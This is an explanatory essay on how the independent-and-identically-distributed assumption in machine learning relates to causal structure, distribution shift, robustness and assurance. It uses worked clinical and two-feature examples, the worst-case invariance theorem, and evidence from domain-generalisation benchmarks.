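# Causal structure and the independent-sample assumption in machine learning: effects on robustness and assurance

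## What the independent-sample assumption says and what a causal model adds

Machine learning means fitting a predictive model to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. A hospital that wants software to spot a lung disease collects records of past patients, each with some measurements (the features) and a known diagnosis (the target). A training algorithm then searches for a function that predicts the diagnosis from the features. Estimating how well that function will do on future patients requires an assumption about how they relate to past patients. The usual assumption is that data points are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that every data point comes from the same probability distribution and that, to someone who already knows that distribution, no data point gives information about any other.

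Critics think the independent-sample assumption leaves out the causal processes that produced the data. They believe this is why systems with excellent test scores fail when conditions change, and why engineers struggle to certify such systems as safe. Part of this dispute is substantive, but part of it comes from people using "independent" to mean several different things, so it helps to define the terms before taking sides.

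### What the assumption buys

Data points (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) are i.i.d. if their joint probability is the product P(x₁, y₁) × … × P(xₙ, yₙ), with the same P in every factor. According to *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), one reason to want this property is that it makes the target of inference well defined, because there is a single distribution to learn about.

A developer wants to know the average loss of a predictor f over the whole distribution P, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where the loss ℓ might be the squared error, or 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) calls this the population risk and treats it as the quantity that benchmarks estimate and learning algorithms are meant to minimise. Developers can't compute it because P is unknown, so standard training picks the model with the lowest average loss on the training data, which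 is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

Training error understates a model's true error, so developers hold some data back and test on it. Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 held-out patients wrong, for an estimated error of 5%. Under the i.i.d. assumption, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), about 0.7 percentage points, so the true error very probably lies between 3.6% and 6.4%. This calculation requires a fresh test set but no medical knowledge. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), developers can use the same n test examples to evaluate k predictors fixed in advance, with a maximum estimation error that grows only like √(log k / n), but a developer who picks the predictor with the best test score will underestimate its true error, sometimes substantially.

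Schölkopf (2019), in *Causality for Machine Learning*, lists i.i.d. data among the reasons for the field's successes, along with large datasets, flexible models and fast computers. He adds that engineers often take steps to make their data i.i.d. In DeepMind's "experience replay", for example, a learning agent stores its observations and trains on them in shuffled order.

The guarantee covers only new points from the same distribution as the training data. Cho (2024), in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*, writes p\* for that distribution and q\* for the distribution in use, and the argument from test error to error in use assumes that q\* = p\*. Testing on a held-out set cannot check this assumption, because the held-out set also comes from p\*.

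### Three matters under one phrase

A dataset can be written as a table with one row per data point and one column per variable. *Symmetries and Causality* (2026) accordingly gives every quantity two indices, one for the variable (column) and one for the sample (row). The i.i.d. condition requires the rows to be independent of each other and to share one joint distribution, but it allows the variables within a row to depend on each other in any way.

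Dependence between data points is a matter of rows. If 100 patients contribute ten scans each, the hospital does not have 1,000 independent points, and a random split will put scans of the same patient on both sides of the test. Cho's example is a stock forecaster whose user trades on the predictions, so that the next stock of interest depends on how the last trade went. (Many results survive under exchangeability, a weaker condition under which only the order of the points must be irrelevant, and *Causality in the human niche* (2025) notes that some kinds of dependence even add a useful learning signal.)

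Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model is used on. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes a brain tumour model developed on research scans of mostly older patients, taken on a 3-tesla machine, and then used in clinics with 1.5-tesla machines and a different mix of ages. The samples within each dataset can still be independent of one another.

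Causal relations among the variables hold between the columns of a dataset. For example, smoking causes lung disease, which causes coughing. The i.i.d. assumption is about the rows, so it is compatible with these relations. If the columns were independent of one another, the features would carry no information about the target, and a model could not learn to predict it from them.

These are easy to confuse, partly because they share a vocabulary. *Lecture notes* (2026), a course text on learning theory, explains the independence half of i.i.d. as the absence of "spurious correlations" between samples, with repeated data points as the example. In the causal literature, a spurious correlation is normally between variables, which are the columns of a dataset rather than its rows. The two problems also need different remedies, since removing duplicates and splitting the data by patient deals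 with dependent rows but not with a misleading column.

### Independent records with a misleading correlation

A headache survey shows how clean the rows can be while the columns mislead. Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference*, imagine asking many people how bad their headache was at the start (Z), how much aspirin they took (T) and how long the headache lasted (Y). Worse headaches lead people to take more aspirin and also last longer, while aspirin itself shortens them:

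T = Zᵃ × noise  Y = (Zᵇ / Tᶜ) × noise

The data are i.i.d. by construction, because the same equations produce every record and each person's record is independent of everyone else's given the parameters. With the values in the paper's plot (a = 1.5, b = 2.68, c = 1), the paper's covariances imply that people who took twice the dose had headaches that lasted about 55% longer on average. But assigning someone twice the dose, regardless of their headache, would halve the headache's expected duration.

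Initial severity is a confounder here, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate beyond any effect of one on the other. Dose is a useful feature for predicting duration within the survey, and a held-out sample of respondents would confirm that. In a trial where doctors assign the doses at random, the same association reverses. People worried about deployment call a correlation spurious if it helps prediction in the training data but can vanish or reverse in another domain, such as another hospital, another year, or another way of assigning doses. Cho uses "spurious" more broadly, for any dependence that flows along a non-causal path, and leaves open whether a predictor should drop all such dependence or only the unstable part.

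More data of the same kind will not help, because a million survey responses would only make the 55% figure more precise. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) similarly argues that even a "perfect" medical imaging model, with no error on its training data, would reproduce the bias in that data.

### An argument that runs the matters together

In *AI for Science*, a research agenda from a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, Berens, Cranmer and colleagues (2023) trace many mistakes about cause and effect to the i.i.d. assumption. They say that almost all data from real-world systems violate it "given the interconnectedness of different variables".

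This does not follow as stated, because interconnected variables are a fact about columns, and the headache survey has interconnected variables and i.i.d. rows. The sentence would be about dependent rows if it meant measurements linked across time and space, as in the climate records that the agenda discusses elsewhere, but the examples around it suggest that it is about changed environments. One is a story, which the agenda calls apocryphal, of a 1980s system that told American from Soviet tanks by the graininess of the photographs and the snow in the background. Another is software for detecting collapsed lungs that had learned to detect the tube doctors insert to treat them. The benefits that Berens and colleagues expect from causal methods also concern coping with changed environments.

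So the agenda is about distribution shift, and it uses causal relations among variables to explain why shift does damage. None of its examples involve dependence between data points. A similar argument that is sound is that when variables are causally connected, a change to one part of a system alters many of the associations elsewhere in it, so a model that relied on those associations makes errors. That argument assumes that something will change and that the model relies on an association the change disturbs, but neither assumption is about whether the training rows were independent.

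### What a causal model adds

Take an invented clinic that wants to predict a lung disease. It records whether each patient smokes, has the disease, has a cough, and has tobacco-stained fingers. A structural causal model gives one equation per variable, with the direct causes and a noise term on the right:

- smoking := noise₁
- disease := f(smoking, noise₂)
- cough := g(disease, noise₃)
- stains := h(smoking, noise₄)

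Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the causal graph: smoking → disease → cough, and smoking → stains. Each equation is a mechanism and can also be written as a conditional probability, such as the chance of a cough given the disease. Multiplying the mechanisms together gives the ordinary joint distribution, P(smoking) × P(disease | smoking) × P(cough | disease) × P(stains | smoking). The sign ":=" marks the direction from cause to effect, which the joint distribution lacks. Giving a patient the disease would produce a cough, but making a patient cough would not produce the disease.

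Schölkopf's definition also requires the noise terms to be independent of each other, since otherwise the model is missing a common cause. Independence here is an assumption about the columns of the data, and it can fail even when the rows are i.i.d.

The equations add to the distribution a description of what happens under an intervention, which replaces one mechanism and leaves the others as they were. Suppose 60% of patients smoke, 30% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have the disease, and half of smokers and a tenth of non-smokers have stained fingers. Then 27% of patients with stained fingers have the disease, against 16% of those with clean ones. If a nurse scrubs everybody's fingers, the rate among patients with clean fingers becomes 20%, the rate in the whole clinic, because scrubbing replaces the stain equation and leaves the smoking and disease equations unchanged. Causal writers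 mark the difference between observing and intervening with a "do" operator, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues define the effect of T on Y as confounded whenever P(y | t) differs from P(y | do(t)).

They themselves consider the special notation optional. One can write an ordinary joint probability model that covers both the observed world and the altered one, and state which parts the two share. That seems right, but the substantive assumption is which parts stay the same, and somebody still has to supply it because the observed table does not settle it.

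Smoking is a causal feature, an input that is one of the disease's causes. Cough is an anti-causal feature, an input that is one of the disease's effects. Stained fingers are neither, and predict the disease only through the confounder. For images, Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether digitally editing the picture before it was labelled could have changed the label. It could if the label is a dermatologist's opinion formed by looking at the photograph, so the image is a cause of the label. If the label is a biopsy result, editing the photograph would not change it, and the image is an effect of the disease.

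To connect this with distribution shift, suppose that 80% of people with the disease cough, and 10% of those without it. The table gives the chance of disease for several kinds of patient in three settings: the original clinic, a village clinic where only 10% smoke, and the original clinic after a new treatment cuts coughing among people with the disease to 20%.

| Chance of disease given… | Original clinic | Village clinic | After new treatment |
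|---|---|---|---|
| smoker | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| cough | 67% | 39% | 33% |
| smoker with a cough | 77% | 77% | 46% |
| stained fingers | 27% | 14% | 27% |

Patients can be i.i.d. within each of these settings. Each shift comes from changing a single mechanism, and the graph shows which rows of the table will change. The smoking row stays the same in all three, but it would change if the way smoking causes the disease changed. It is also the less informative row for a smoker who has a cough. Using an effect of the disease is not always a mistake, since in the village a model that uses both smoking and cough predicts well.

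### Robustness and assurance

People often call a model robust without saying what it is robust to. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that a robustness claim must specify four things: a target that should stay stable, a modifier that may change, the range of those changes, and a tolerance. The target is robust if no intervention on the modifier within that range moves the target by more than the tolerance. For the clinic, the target might be the gap between predicted and actual risk, the modifier the share of smokers, the range 10% to 60%, and the tolerance five percentage points. A model fitted at the original clinic that uses both smoking and cough meets this standard. A model that uses cough alone does not, because it predicts a 67% risk for village patients when the actual risk is 39%. Neither model meets the standard if the modifier is the new treatment.

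No model can be robust to every change in distribution, so the changes must be specified. Cho gives a short proof for yes-or-no targets. Suppose the new distribution keeps the same inputs but swaps the probabilities of the two answers, so that q\*(y | x) = 1 − p\*(y | x). Anything a model learned about the old distribution now makes its predictions worse, and it could have avoided this only by learning nothing.

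Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will perform acceptably in a given use. Engineers set it out in an assurance case, a structured written argument that includes its evidence and assumptions. Robustness is a property of the system, whereas assurance depends on what people can show about it. A model may therefore be robust without anyone being able to demonstrate it, and a fragile model may be acceptable for a narrow use under conditions that the hospital can check.

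Test accuracy alone is weak evidence for this purpose. Freiesleben and Grote cite a system for diagnosing diabetic eye disease that matched certified ophthalmologists during development but could not grade many of the images in a field study in Thailand because of poor lighting. Monitoring after release is hard because, as Castro and colleagues point out, real patients arrive without a known correct diagnosis. Developers also cannot easily test whether training and deployment data match. Freiesleben and Grote say that doing so for high-dimensional data takes vast datasets and computing resources, so the i.i.d. assumption mostly rests on domain knowledge. In an assurance case, "the data in use will resemble the test data" is therefore a substantive claim that needs defending.

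There are four main views about what to do. Defenders of causal prediction would build models on the mechanisms that produce the target, because they expect those mechanisms to persist when other things change. A second group would keep every feature that helps and train on more varied data, because they think discarding informative features lowers accuracy and broad data already covers much of what will change. A third, more statistical group sees dependence as a fault in how people sample and split their data, and thinks it can be fixed without a causal model. A fourth group would identify the shifts that could plausibly occur in a given use and guard against those, accepting failure outside that range in exchange for better performance within it.

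## The case for building prediction on causal mechanisms

Defenders of causal prediction expect the target's mechanism to stay the same when other parts of the system change, because they believe the processes that generate data are largely separate. The best-known advocates are Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, Bernhard Schölkopf, who works on machine learning, and the statisticians Jonas Peters and Peter Bühlmann. Schölkopf traces the idea to economics in the 1940s, when Trygve Haavelmo assumed that changing one equation of a model would leave the others intact, and Ragnar Frisch and his co-authors held that the most basic question about any relation is how autonomous it is.

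### Independent causal mechanisms

Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, explain the idea with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Each station has an altitude A and an average annual temperature T, and there are two ways to factorise their joint distribution:

P(A, T) = P(A) × P(T | A)

P(A, T) = P(T) × P(A | T)

The joint distribution of altitude A and temperature T at weather stations can be written as P(A) × P(T | A) or as P(T) × P(A | T), and both are correct in Austria and Switzerland. The first follows the causal order, since altitude affects temperature. P(A) differs between the countries because their stations stand at different heights, but P(T | A) reflects the physics of how air cools with height and should be roughly the same. In the second, both factors change. By Bayes' rule, P(A | T) equals P(T | A) × P(A) / P(T), so it depends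 on where the stations are. A model that predicts temperature from altitude in Austria can therefore be reused in Switzerland, but one that predicts altitude from temperature probably can't.

The general version is the principle of independent causal mechanisms. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen state that a causal process consists of "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other". Mechanisms do not influence each other if changing one leaves the others unchanged, and they do not inform each other if knowing some of them gives no information about another. Both conditions differ from the independence in "i.i.d.", and neither requires the variables to be independent. Altitude and temperature are strongly dependent even if their two mechanisms neither inform nor influence each other.

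Schölkopf compares this principle to an assumption people make when they look at things. The Beuchet chair is an optical illusion in which two separate objects look like a single chair from one particular spot. Viewers assume that the layout of the objects has nothing to do with where they themselves are standing. That assumption is nearly always correct, but it fails here because somebody arranged the pieces with the viewpoint in mind. The principle likewise usually holds but has exceptions.

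The argument for robustness also depends on how distributions change. Any change in a joint distribution must come from a change in at least one mechanism. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen hypothesise that small changes usually affect only a few mechanisms, which they call "sparse mechanism shift". In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) include changes that nobody makes on purpose, such as gradual changes in people's tastes or a mismatch between carefully controlled training data and the data in use. They expect a system built from causal modules to need fewer examples in a new domain, because it has to relearn only the modules that changed.

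A predictor based on the target's own mechanism will still work if that mechanism has not changed. But the hypothesis concerns only how many mechanisms change, so even if it is true, the target's could be one of those that change.

Semi-supervised learning provides some evidence for the principle. Developers supplement a small set of labelled examples with many unlabelled ones, which show how the inputs X are distributed but not what the target Y is. If X causes Y, then P(X) and P(Y | X) are separate mechanisms, knowing one tells you nothing about the other, and the unlabelled examples should not help. If Y causes X, they can help. For example, images of handwritten digits form clusters because people intend to write particular digits, and a learner can find these clusters without labels. Schölkopf and his collaborators predicted this difference in 2011 and then found that published benchmark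 studies agreed with them. This is a real success, because few people would have made the prediction otherwise. However, the prediction tests whether knowing one mechanism tells you about another, while robustness depends on whether one mechanism influences another, so the result supports the general picture more than any particular claim about distribution shift.

### A two-feature example

How much a causal predictor gains or loses depends on the size of the shift, and a small linear model makes this easy to calculate. It is a special case of one that Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, analyse. There is one cause of the target, X₁, and one effect of it, X₂:

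- X₁ := noise
- Y := X₁ + N
- X₂ := gY + M

X₁ and the noise terms N and M are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. For example, X₁ could be exposure to a toxin, Y the severity of a disease and X₂ a symptom score. The number g is how strongly the disease affects the symptom score, and only g differs between domains.

Take any linear predictor aX₁ + bX₂. Substituting the equations, its error is (1 − a − bg)X₁ + (1 − bg)N − bM. The three terms are independent, so the mean squared error is

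(1 − a − bg)² + (1 − bg)² + b².

Suppose the training data come from a domain with g = 1. Setting a = 1 − b removes the first term and leaves (1 − b)² + b², which is smallest at b = ½. The best predictor is therefore (X₁ + X₂)/2, with an error of 0.5. The causal predictor, X₁ alone, has an error of 1. Empirical risk minimisation will select the mixed predictor, and its error on a held-out test set will also be half that of the causal predictor.

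Now suppose g = −1 in the new domain, perhaps because doctors there give the sickest patients a drug that suppresses the symptom. The mixed predictor's error rises to 3.5, while the causal predictor's error is still 1. Always guessing zero would give an error of 2 (the variance of Y), so the mixed predictor is worse than using no features.

For general g, putting a = b = ½ into the formula gives

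((1 − g)² + (2 − g)² + 1) / 4 = (g² − 3g + 3) / 2.

This equals 1, the causal predictor's error, when g² − 3g + 1 = 0, so the break-even points are g = (3 ± √5)/2, or about 0.38 and 2.62. The mixed predictor has a lower error than the causal predictor between these points and a higher error outside them. The last column of the table shows the error after refitting both weights to the new domain, which is 1/(1 + g²).

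| g in the new domain | Mixed predictor, (X₁ + X₂)/2 | Causal predictor, X₁ | Refitted to the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.38 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 1 (training) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 2.62 | 1 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.1 |

The non-causal predictor is the better choice over a fairly wide range of shifts. The symptom's link to the disease can weaken by 60%, or more than double, before the causal predictor becomes better. Some shifts help the mixed predictor, because a larger g makes the symptom a clearer sign of the disease. At g = −1 the symptom is exactly as informative as it was in training, but with the opposite sign, so a developer with enough labelled data from the new domain would do better to refit the predictor than to drop the symptom.

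In the training domain, the causal predictor's error is 0.5 higher than the mixed predictor's, but it can't grow however far g moves. If g varies across new domains around its training value of 1 with standard deviation s, the mixed predictor's expected error is (1 + s²)/2, so the causal predictor is better on average only if s is greater than 1. If g varies around 0 instead, the causal predictor is better on average for any s.

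Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a similar result for a predictor trained on data pooled from several domains. On average, the causal predictor does at least as well as the pooled one if the coefficient varies around zero, or if it varies enough around some other value. Their own method did no better than pooling on a dataset about schools, and they suspect this is because its domains were too similar.

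### The worst-case theorem

Suppose a developer commits to a predictor and an opponent then chooses g. If the predictor puts any weight on X₂, the opponent can make the error as large as they like by choosing an extreme g. If that weight is zero, the error is (1 − a)² + 1 for every g, which is smallest at a = 1. So X₁ alone has a lower worst-case error than any other linear predictor.

The same holds much more generally. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) states this result for linear models, and Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a version that allows nonlinear ones. If the features include all the direct causes of Y, no hidden variable confounds them with Y, and the mechanism of Y is the same in every domain, then the predictor E[Y | direct causes] minimises the largest mean squared error over arbitrary interventions on the features.

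The first of the proof's two steps shows that the relation between Y and its direct causes is invariant. Y is a function of its direct causes and a noise term that is independent of them, so the distribution of Y given the causes depends only on that function and the noise distribution. By assumption, both are the same in every domain. Bühlmann calls this proof trivial and credits the observation to Haavelmo.

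The second step compares the causal predictor with a rival that also uses other features. Take any domain, and construct a new one in which the causes and the target have the same joint distribution as before, but someone has set the other features at random, independently of both. This is a possible intervention on the features. In the new domain the other features carry no information about Y, so the rival cannot beat the causal predictor, which is already the best guess from the causes. Meanwhile the causal predictor's error is the same as in the original domain, because it uses only the causes. So for every domain there is another in which the rival does at least as badly as the causal predictor did in the first, and the rival's worst case cannot be better. (The row for g = 0 in the table is a domain of this kind, since X₂ is then pure noise.)

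This proof allows other predictors to tie with the causal one. According to *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023), the statistician Nicolai Meinshausen has stated a stronger result for linear models, that the causal predictor is the only optimum if interventions of any strength can target every variable except Y.

The theorem is correct, so what is open to dispute is whether its assumptions hold in a given application.

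**No hidden confounding.** An unmeasured cause of Y does no harm if it is unrelated to the measured features and its distribution stays the same, because it is then just part of the noise. It is a problem if it also affects the features. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) points out that an intervention on the features can then change the distribution of Y given the features alone, even though it leaves the distribution of Y given the features and the hidden variable unchanged. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) makes the same point about causal coefficients. If nobody had recorded initial severity in the headache survey, a regression of duration on dose would fail in a randomised trial, even though dose is a real cause of duration.

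The weather stations illustrate the effect of a change in the distribution of an omitted cause. Latitude also affects temperature, but it hardly differs between Austria and Switzerland, so the relation between altitude and temperature appears stable across the two countries. That relation would not hold in Ecuador, where the average temperature at 2,800 metres is mild, whereas in the Alps it is below freezing. Christiansen and colleagues extend the theorem to hidden confounders for certain sets of interventions. With hidden confounders, however, ordinary regression on the causes no longer recovers the causal function, and the developer needs another source of information, such as an outside variable that shifts the features without affecting the target directly.

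The causal predictor is robust to changes elsewhere in the system, but it is more fragile than the mixed predictor when the target's own mechanism changes. Suppose that in the two-feature example g stays at 1 but the target's equation changes from Y = X₁ + N to Y = −X₁ + N. The causal predictor's error rises from 1 to 5, while the mixed predictor's rises from 0.5 to 1.5. The mixed predictor does better because X₂ is an effect of Y and so still carries information about Y after the change, which the causal predictor does not use.

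Nobody can verify this assumption in advance. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues can test whether invariance holds across the training domains, but not whether it holds in the new domain. They don't believe any nontrivial guarantee is possible without such an assumption. That seems right, and it applies to rival approaches as well. Still, the guarantee is only as good as the developer's reasons for thinking that the target's mechanism will stay the same.

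The opponent in the theorem can change the features in any way and by any amount, but real changes usually have limits. If g could only lie between 0.5 and 2, the mixed predictor's worst error would be 0.88, while the causal predictor's would still be 1. Christiansen and colleagues acknowledge the objection that causal methods may be too conservative for this reason, and note that when interventions in linear models are bounded, other predictors have the lowest worst-case error.

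*Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) proves that dropping only the features whose mechanisms are likely to change, and keeping all the stable ones, does not always give the best worst-case performance. A smaller set of stable features can do better.

The theorem treats the causal function as known. In practice the developer has to estimate how Y depends on its causes from training data that cover only some values of those causes. A model of lung disease fitted to people who smoke up to 20 cigarettes a day, for example, has no data on people who smoke 60. Christiansen and colleagues show that generalising beyond the training range requires strong assumptions about the form of the function, such as that it continues in a straight line. So a correct causal graph and stable mechanisms aren't enough to extrapolate in this way.

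### Predicting causes from their effects

Most prediction tasks differ from those for which the theorem is useful. In *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf argue that most machine learning is anti-causal, meaning that it infers causes from their effects. When someone writes a 7, their intention causes the marks on the paper, and the classifier has to infer the intention from the marks. Identifying an object from a photograph, or someone's mood from their behaviour, also means inferring a cause from its effects. Schölkopf recalls that his group noticed this while developing their ideas about invariance, which they had hoped to apply to ordinary classifiers.

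The principle of independent mechanisms therefore gives no reason to expect an ordinary classifier to be stable when Y causes X. In that case P(X | Y) is stable, but the classifier learns P(Y | X), which also depends on how common each value of Y is. This is why the chance of disease given a cough fell to 39% in the village clinic, though the disease produced coughs exactly as before.

If all the features are effects of the target, the set of direct causes is empty, and the theorem's causal predictor is a constant, the average of Y. This is sometimes sensible. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues describe a yeast gene whose activity is strongly correlated with that of a target gene but does not cause it. When experimenters delete the first gene, the correlation is useless, and guessing the target's average activity is reasonable. But for handwritten digits, a constant prediction would mean ignoring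 the image. That is optimal in the worst case only because the theorem allows every image to be replaced with something unrelated to the digit, and no one designs a digit reader for that situation. Most image and speech tasks therefore need a different approach from using only the causes.

Advocates instead recommend learning the stable mechanism from cause to effect, then reasoning backwards from it. This is easy in the clinic. If a doctor knows that 80% of people with the disease cough, that 10% of people without it do, and that 7.5% of the village has the disease, Bayes' rule gives the correct probability that a villager with a cough has it: 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.0925), or 39%. The doctor has to find out how common the disease is in the village, but doesn't have to relearn how often people with and without it cough.

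For images, Kilbertus and colleagues propose a search. The system guesses a cause, uses a causal model to predict its effect, compares that with what it observed, and repeats until the two match. To recognise a cat, it could render three-dimensional objects from every angle until one of them reproduced the photograph. They prove that if the causal model is known and deterministic and there are finitely many possible causes, the search always finds a valid cause when one exists, because it can try them all. Real problems have far too many candidates for this, so they suggest using an ordinary classifier to supply good guesses and the causal model to check them.

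Schölkopf cites a 2019 experiment that gives this some support. In it, modelling how images arise served as a defence against adversarial attacks, which are changes to an image too small for people to notice but that alter the classifier's answer. However, the causal model is hard to obtain. We can imagine a rendering engine for cats, but it is much less clear what the equivalent would be for a person's mood. Kilbertus and colleagues also accept that ordinary anti-causal learning often works very well, especially when the new data come from the same distribution and the user only wants a coarse label like "7" rather than the full state of the writer's brain.

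The causal variables may also be missing from the data. Photographs consist of pixels, and a causal model needs variables such as objects and lighting. Schölkopf writes that high-level variables for which a simple structural causal model holds are "probably the exception rather than the rule". This concession is significant because the whole argument assumes that there are separate mechanisms to find among the variables the developer is using.

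The argument is strongest when the developer has measured real causes of the target and has reason to expect large changes in everything else. In Schölkopf's example of credit scoring, applicants who want a better score might pay off some of their debt, which probably makes them more likely to repay a new loan, or move to a richer neighbourhood, which probably doesn't. A lender whose model uses addresses gives applicants a reason to break the correlation the model relies on. The applicants then act as the theorem's opponent, since they have both the motive and the means to change the features.

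## The case for using every feature and more varied data

Opponents of causal prediction accept the worst-case theorem but object to planning for the worst case. Most data do not come from people who, like loan applicants, have a motive to break a correlation. Changes between hospitals or between years are often mild, and in the two-feature example the symptom remained worth using across a wide range of changes in its link to the disease. A developer who drops the symptom gives up accuracy now to avoid a loss that may not happen.

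They also point out that the theorem requires measurements of all the target's direct causes, which developers rarely have. When a cause is missing, a feature that is not a cause can stand in for it, so leaving that feature out can make a predictor less robust as well as less accurate.

### A stand-in for a missing cause

Suppose the severity of a lung disease, Y, depends on exposure to a toxin, X₁, and on how much the patient smokes, U. The clinic has no record of smoking, but it scores the tobacco stains on patients' fingers, W. Stains don't cause the disease, but W is a proxy for U, meaning a variable that carries information about an unmeasured one.

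- Y := X₁ + U + N
- W := U + M

X₁, U and the noise terms N and M are independent with mean 0. M has variance 0.25 and the others have variance 1.

The causal predictor, X₁ alone, has error U + N, so its mean squared error is 2. The best weight on W is the covariance of U and W divided by the variance of W, which is 1/1.25 = 0.8. The predictor X₁ + 0.8W has error 0.2U − 0.8M + N, so its mean squared error is 0.04 + 0.16 + 1 = 1.2.

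In a new clinic the patients smoke more, and the mean of U is 2. The causal predictor now underestimates severity by 2 on average, and its error rises to 2 + 2² = 6. The patients' fingers are also more stained, so the predictor that uses the stains underestimates by only 0.4, and its error rises to 1.2 + 0.4² = 1.36. If the mean of U is m, the two errors are 2 + m² and 1.2 + 0.04m², so using the stains is better however much smoking changes. The worst-case theorem doesn't apply, because it requires the distribution of Y given the measured causes to stay the same.

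Defenders of causal prediction can reply that the stains may stop predicting smoking. For example, patients in the new clinic might handle dye at work, so their stain scores would have the same mean and variance as before but be unrelated to smoking.

| New clinic | Error of X₁ | Error of X₁ + 0.8W |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the old one | 2 | 1.2 |
| Patients smoke more | 6 | 1.36 |
| Stains unrelated to smoking | 2 | 2.8 |
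| Both changes | 6 | 6.8 |

In this table, using a broken proxy adds 0.8 to the error, and ignoring a working one can add more than 4. Other failures would be worse. If a new scoring method added a constant c to every stain score in the old clinic, the error would rise by 0.64c², which has no upper limit. The choice therefore depends on whether smoking habits or the link between smoking and stains is more likely to change. Judging that involves mechanisms, so causal knowledge is useful even to a developer who wants to use every feature. *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for unobserved confounders, where causal and correlation-based predictors are each optimal under different kinds of shift.

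The problem is harder when the hidden variable also affects the measured causes. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, simulate a case in which Y rises with X within every domain, but a regression on the pooled data gives a negative slope. Three methods designed for changing distributions also got the direction wrong. Giving the regression summary statistics for each domain, such as the mean and spread of X, recovered the right direction, and adding a proxy for the hidden variable improved the predictions further. Plain ERM on X alone failed too, so the improvement came from the extra information. *Scalable Out-of-distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (2024) describes a method that uses either a single proxy or several training domains, and needs the proxy only during training.

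Reddy and colleagues also compare sets of features on public datasets on topics such as hospital readmission, income and food stamps, using Nastl and Hardt's grouping of the features. With XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, accuracy in new domains was 69.9% using only the clear causes, 76.7% after adding the arguable causes, and 77.0% using every feature. All five training methods they tried did worst in new domains when limited to the clear causes. But nearly all of XGBoost's gain came from the arguable causes, and adding the remaining features slightly lowered accuracy for three of the five methods. The results are therefore strong evidence against using only the clear causes, but much weaker evidence for using every feature.

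### Standard training against specialised methods

Much of the support for this view comes from benchmarks for domain generalisation, the task of training on several domains and predicting well in one the developer has not seen. By 2020 researchers had published more than thirty specialised algorithms for this task, but had tested them on different data and tuned them in different ways. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight of them with ERM under equal conditions.

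Their testbed, DomainBed, had seven image datasets. In one, PACS, the domains are photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. For each dataset, they hid one domain, trained on the others and tested on the hidden one. They tried 20 random choices of hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, for every algorithm. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

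When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose hyperparameters using held-out data from the training domains, empirical risk minimisation (ERM) had an average accuracy of 67.0%, and the best specialised method reached 67.2%. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for a representation of the data on which the same classifier is best in every training domain, reached 66.0%. No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point under any of the three ways of choosing hyperparameters. Their ERM also beat the best published results on four of the datasets, with 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS, for example. They suspect the reasons are a larger network, careful tuning and strong data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images.

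Data augmentation makes this weaker evidence for using every feature. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves describe it as "feature removal", since a network trained on randomly recoloured pictures learns to ignore colour. Somebody has to decide that colour is safe to ignore, which is the kind of judgement defenders of causal prediction want developers to make.

The Colored MNIST dataset was built to contain a spurious correlation between the colour of a handwritten digit and its label, and this correlation differs in each domain. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned on data from the hidden domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. When they tuned on the training domains, both scored about 52%. So IRM can help with the problem it was designed for, but a developer without data from the new domain may be unable to find the settings that make it work.

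Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, found much the same in medicine. They tested eight methods, including ERM, on intensive-care records from four regions and chest X-rays from four sites. On the X-rays, no method was consistently much better than ERM. They also created artificial shifts, for example by adding a feature that was a corrupted copy of the diagnosis and changing how often it was wrong. Some specialised methods then did marginally better than ERM, but only when the spurious correlation was strong. This roughly matches the two-feature example, where the causal predictor is better only after a large change.

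### Accuracy on the line

If shifts are usually mild, a model that does better on the original distribution should also do better on a new one. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested this with more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They trained many models on one distribution, measured each model's accuracy on that distribution and on a shifted one, and plotted the two against each other. (They used a scale that stretches out accuracies near 0% and 100%.)

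The points often fell almost exactly on a straight line. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and tested on a new collection made in a similar way. For satellite images from later years, the figure was 98.4%. Accuracy usually fell on the new data, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. More training data, longer training or different hyperparameters moved models along the line but not away from it.

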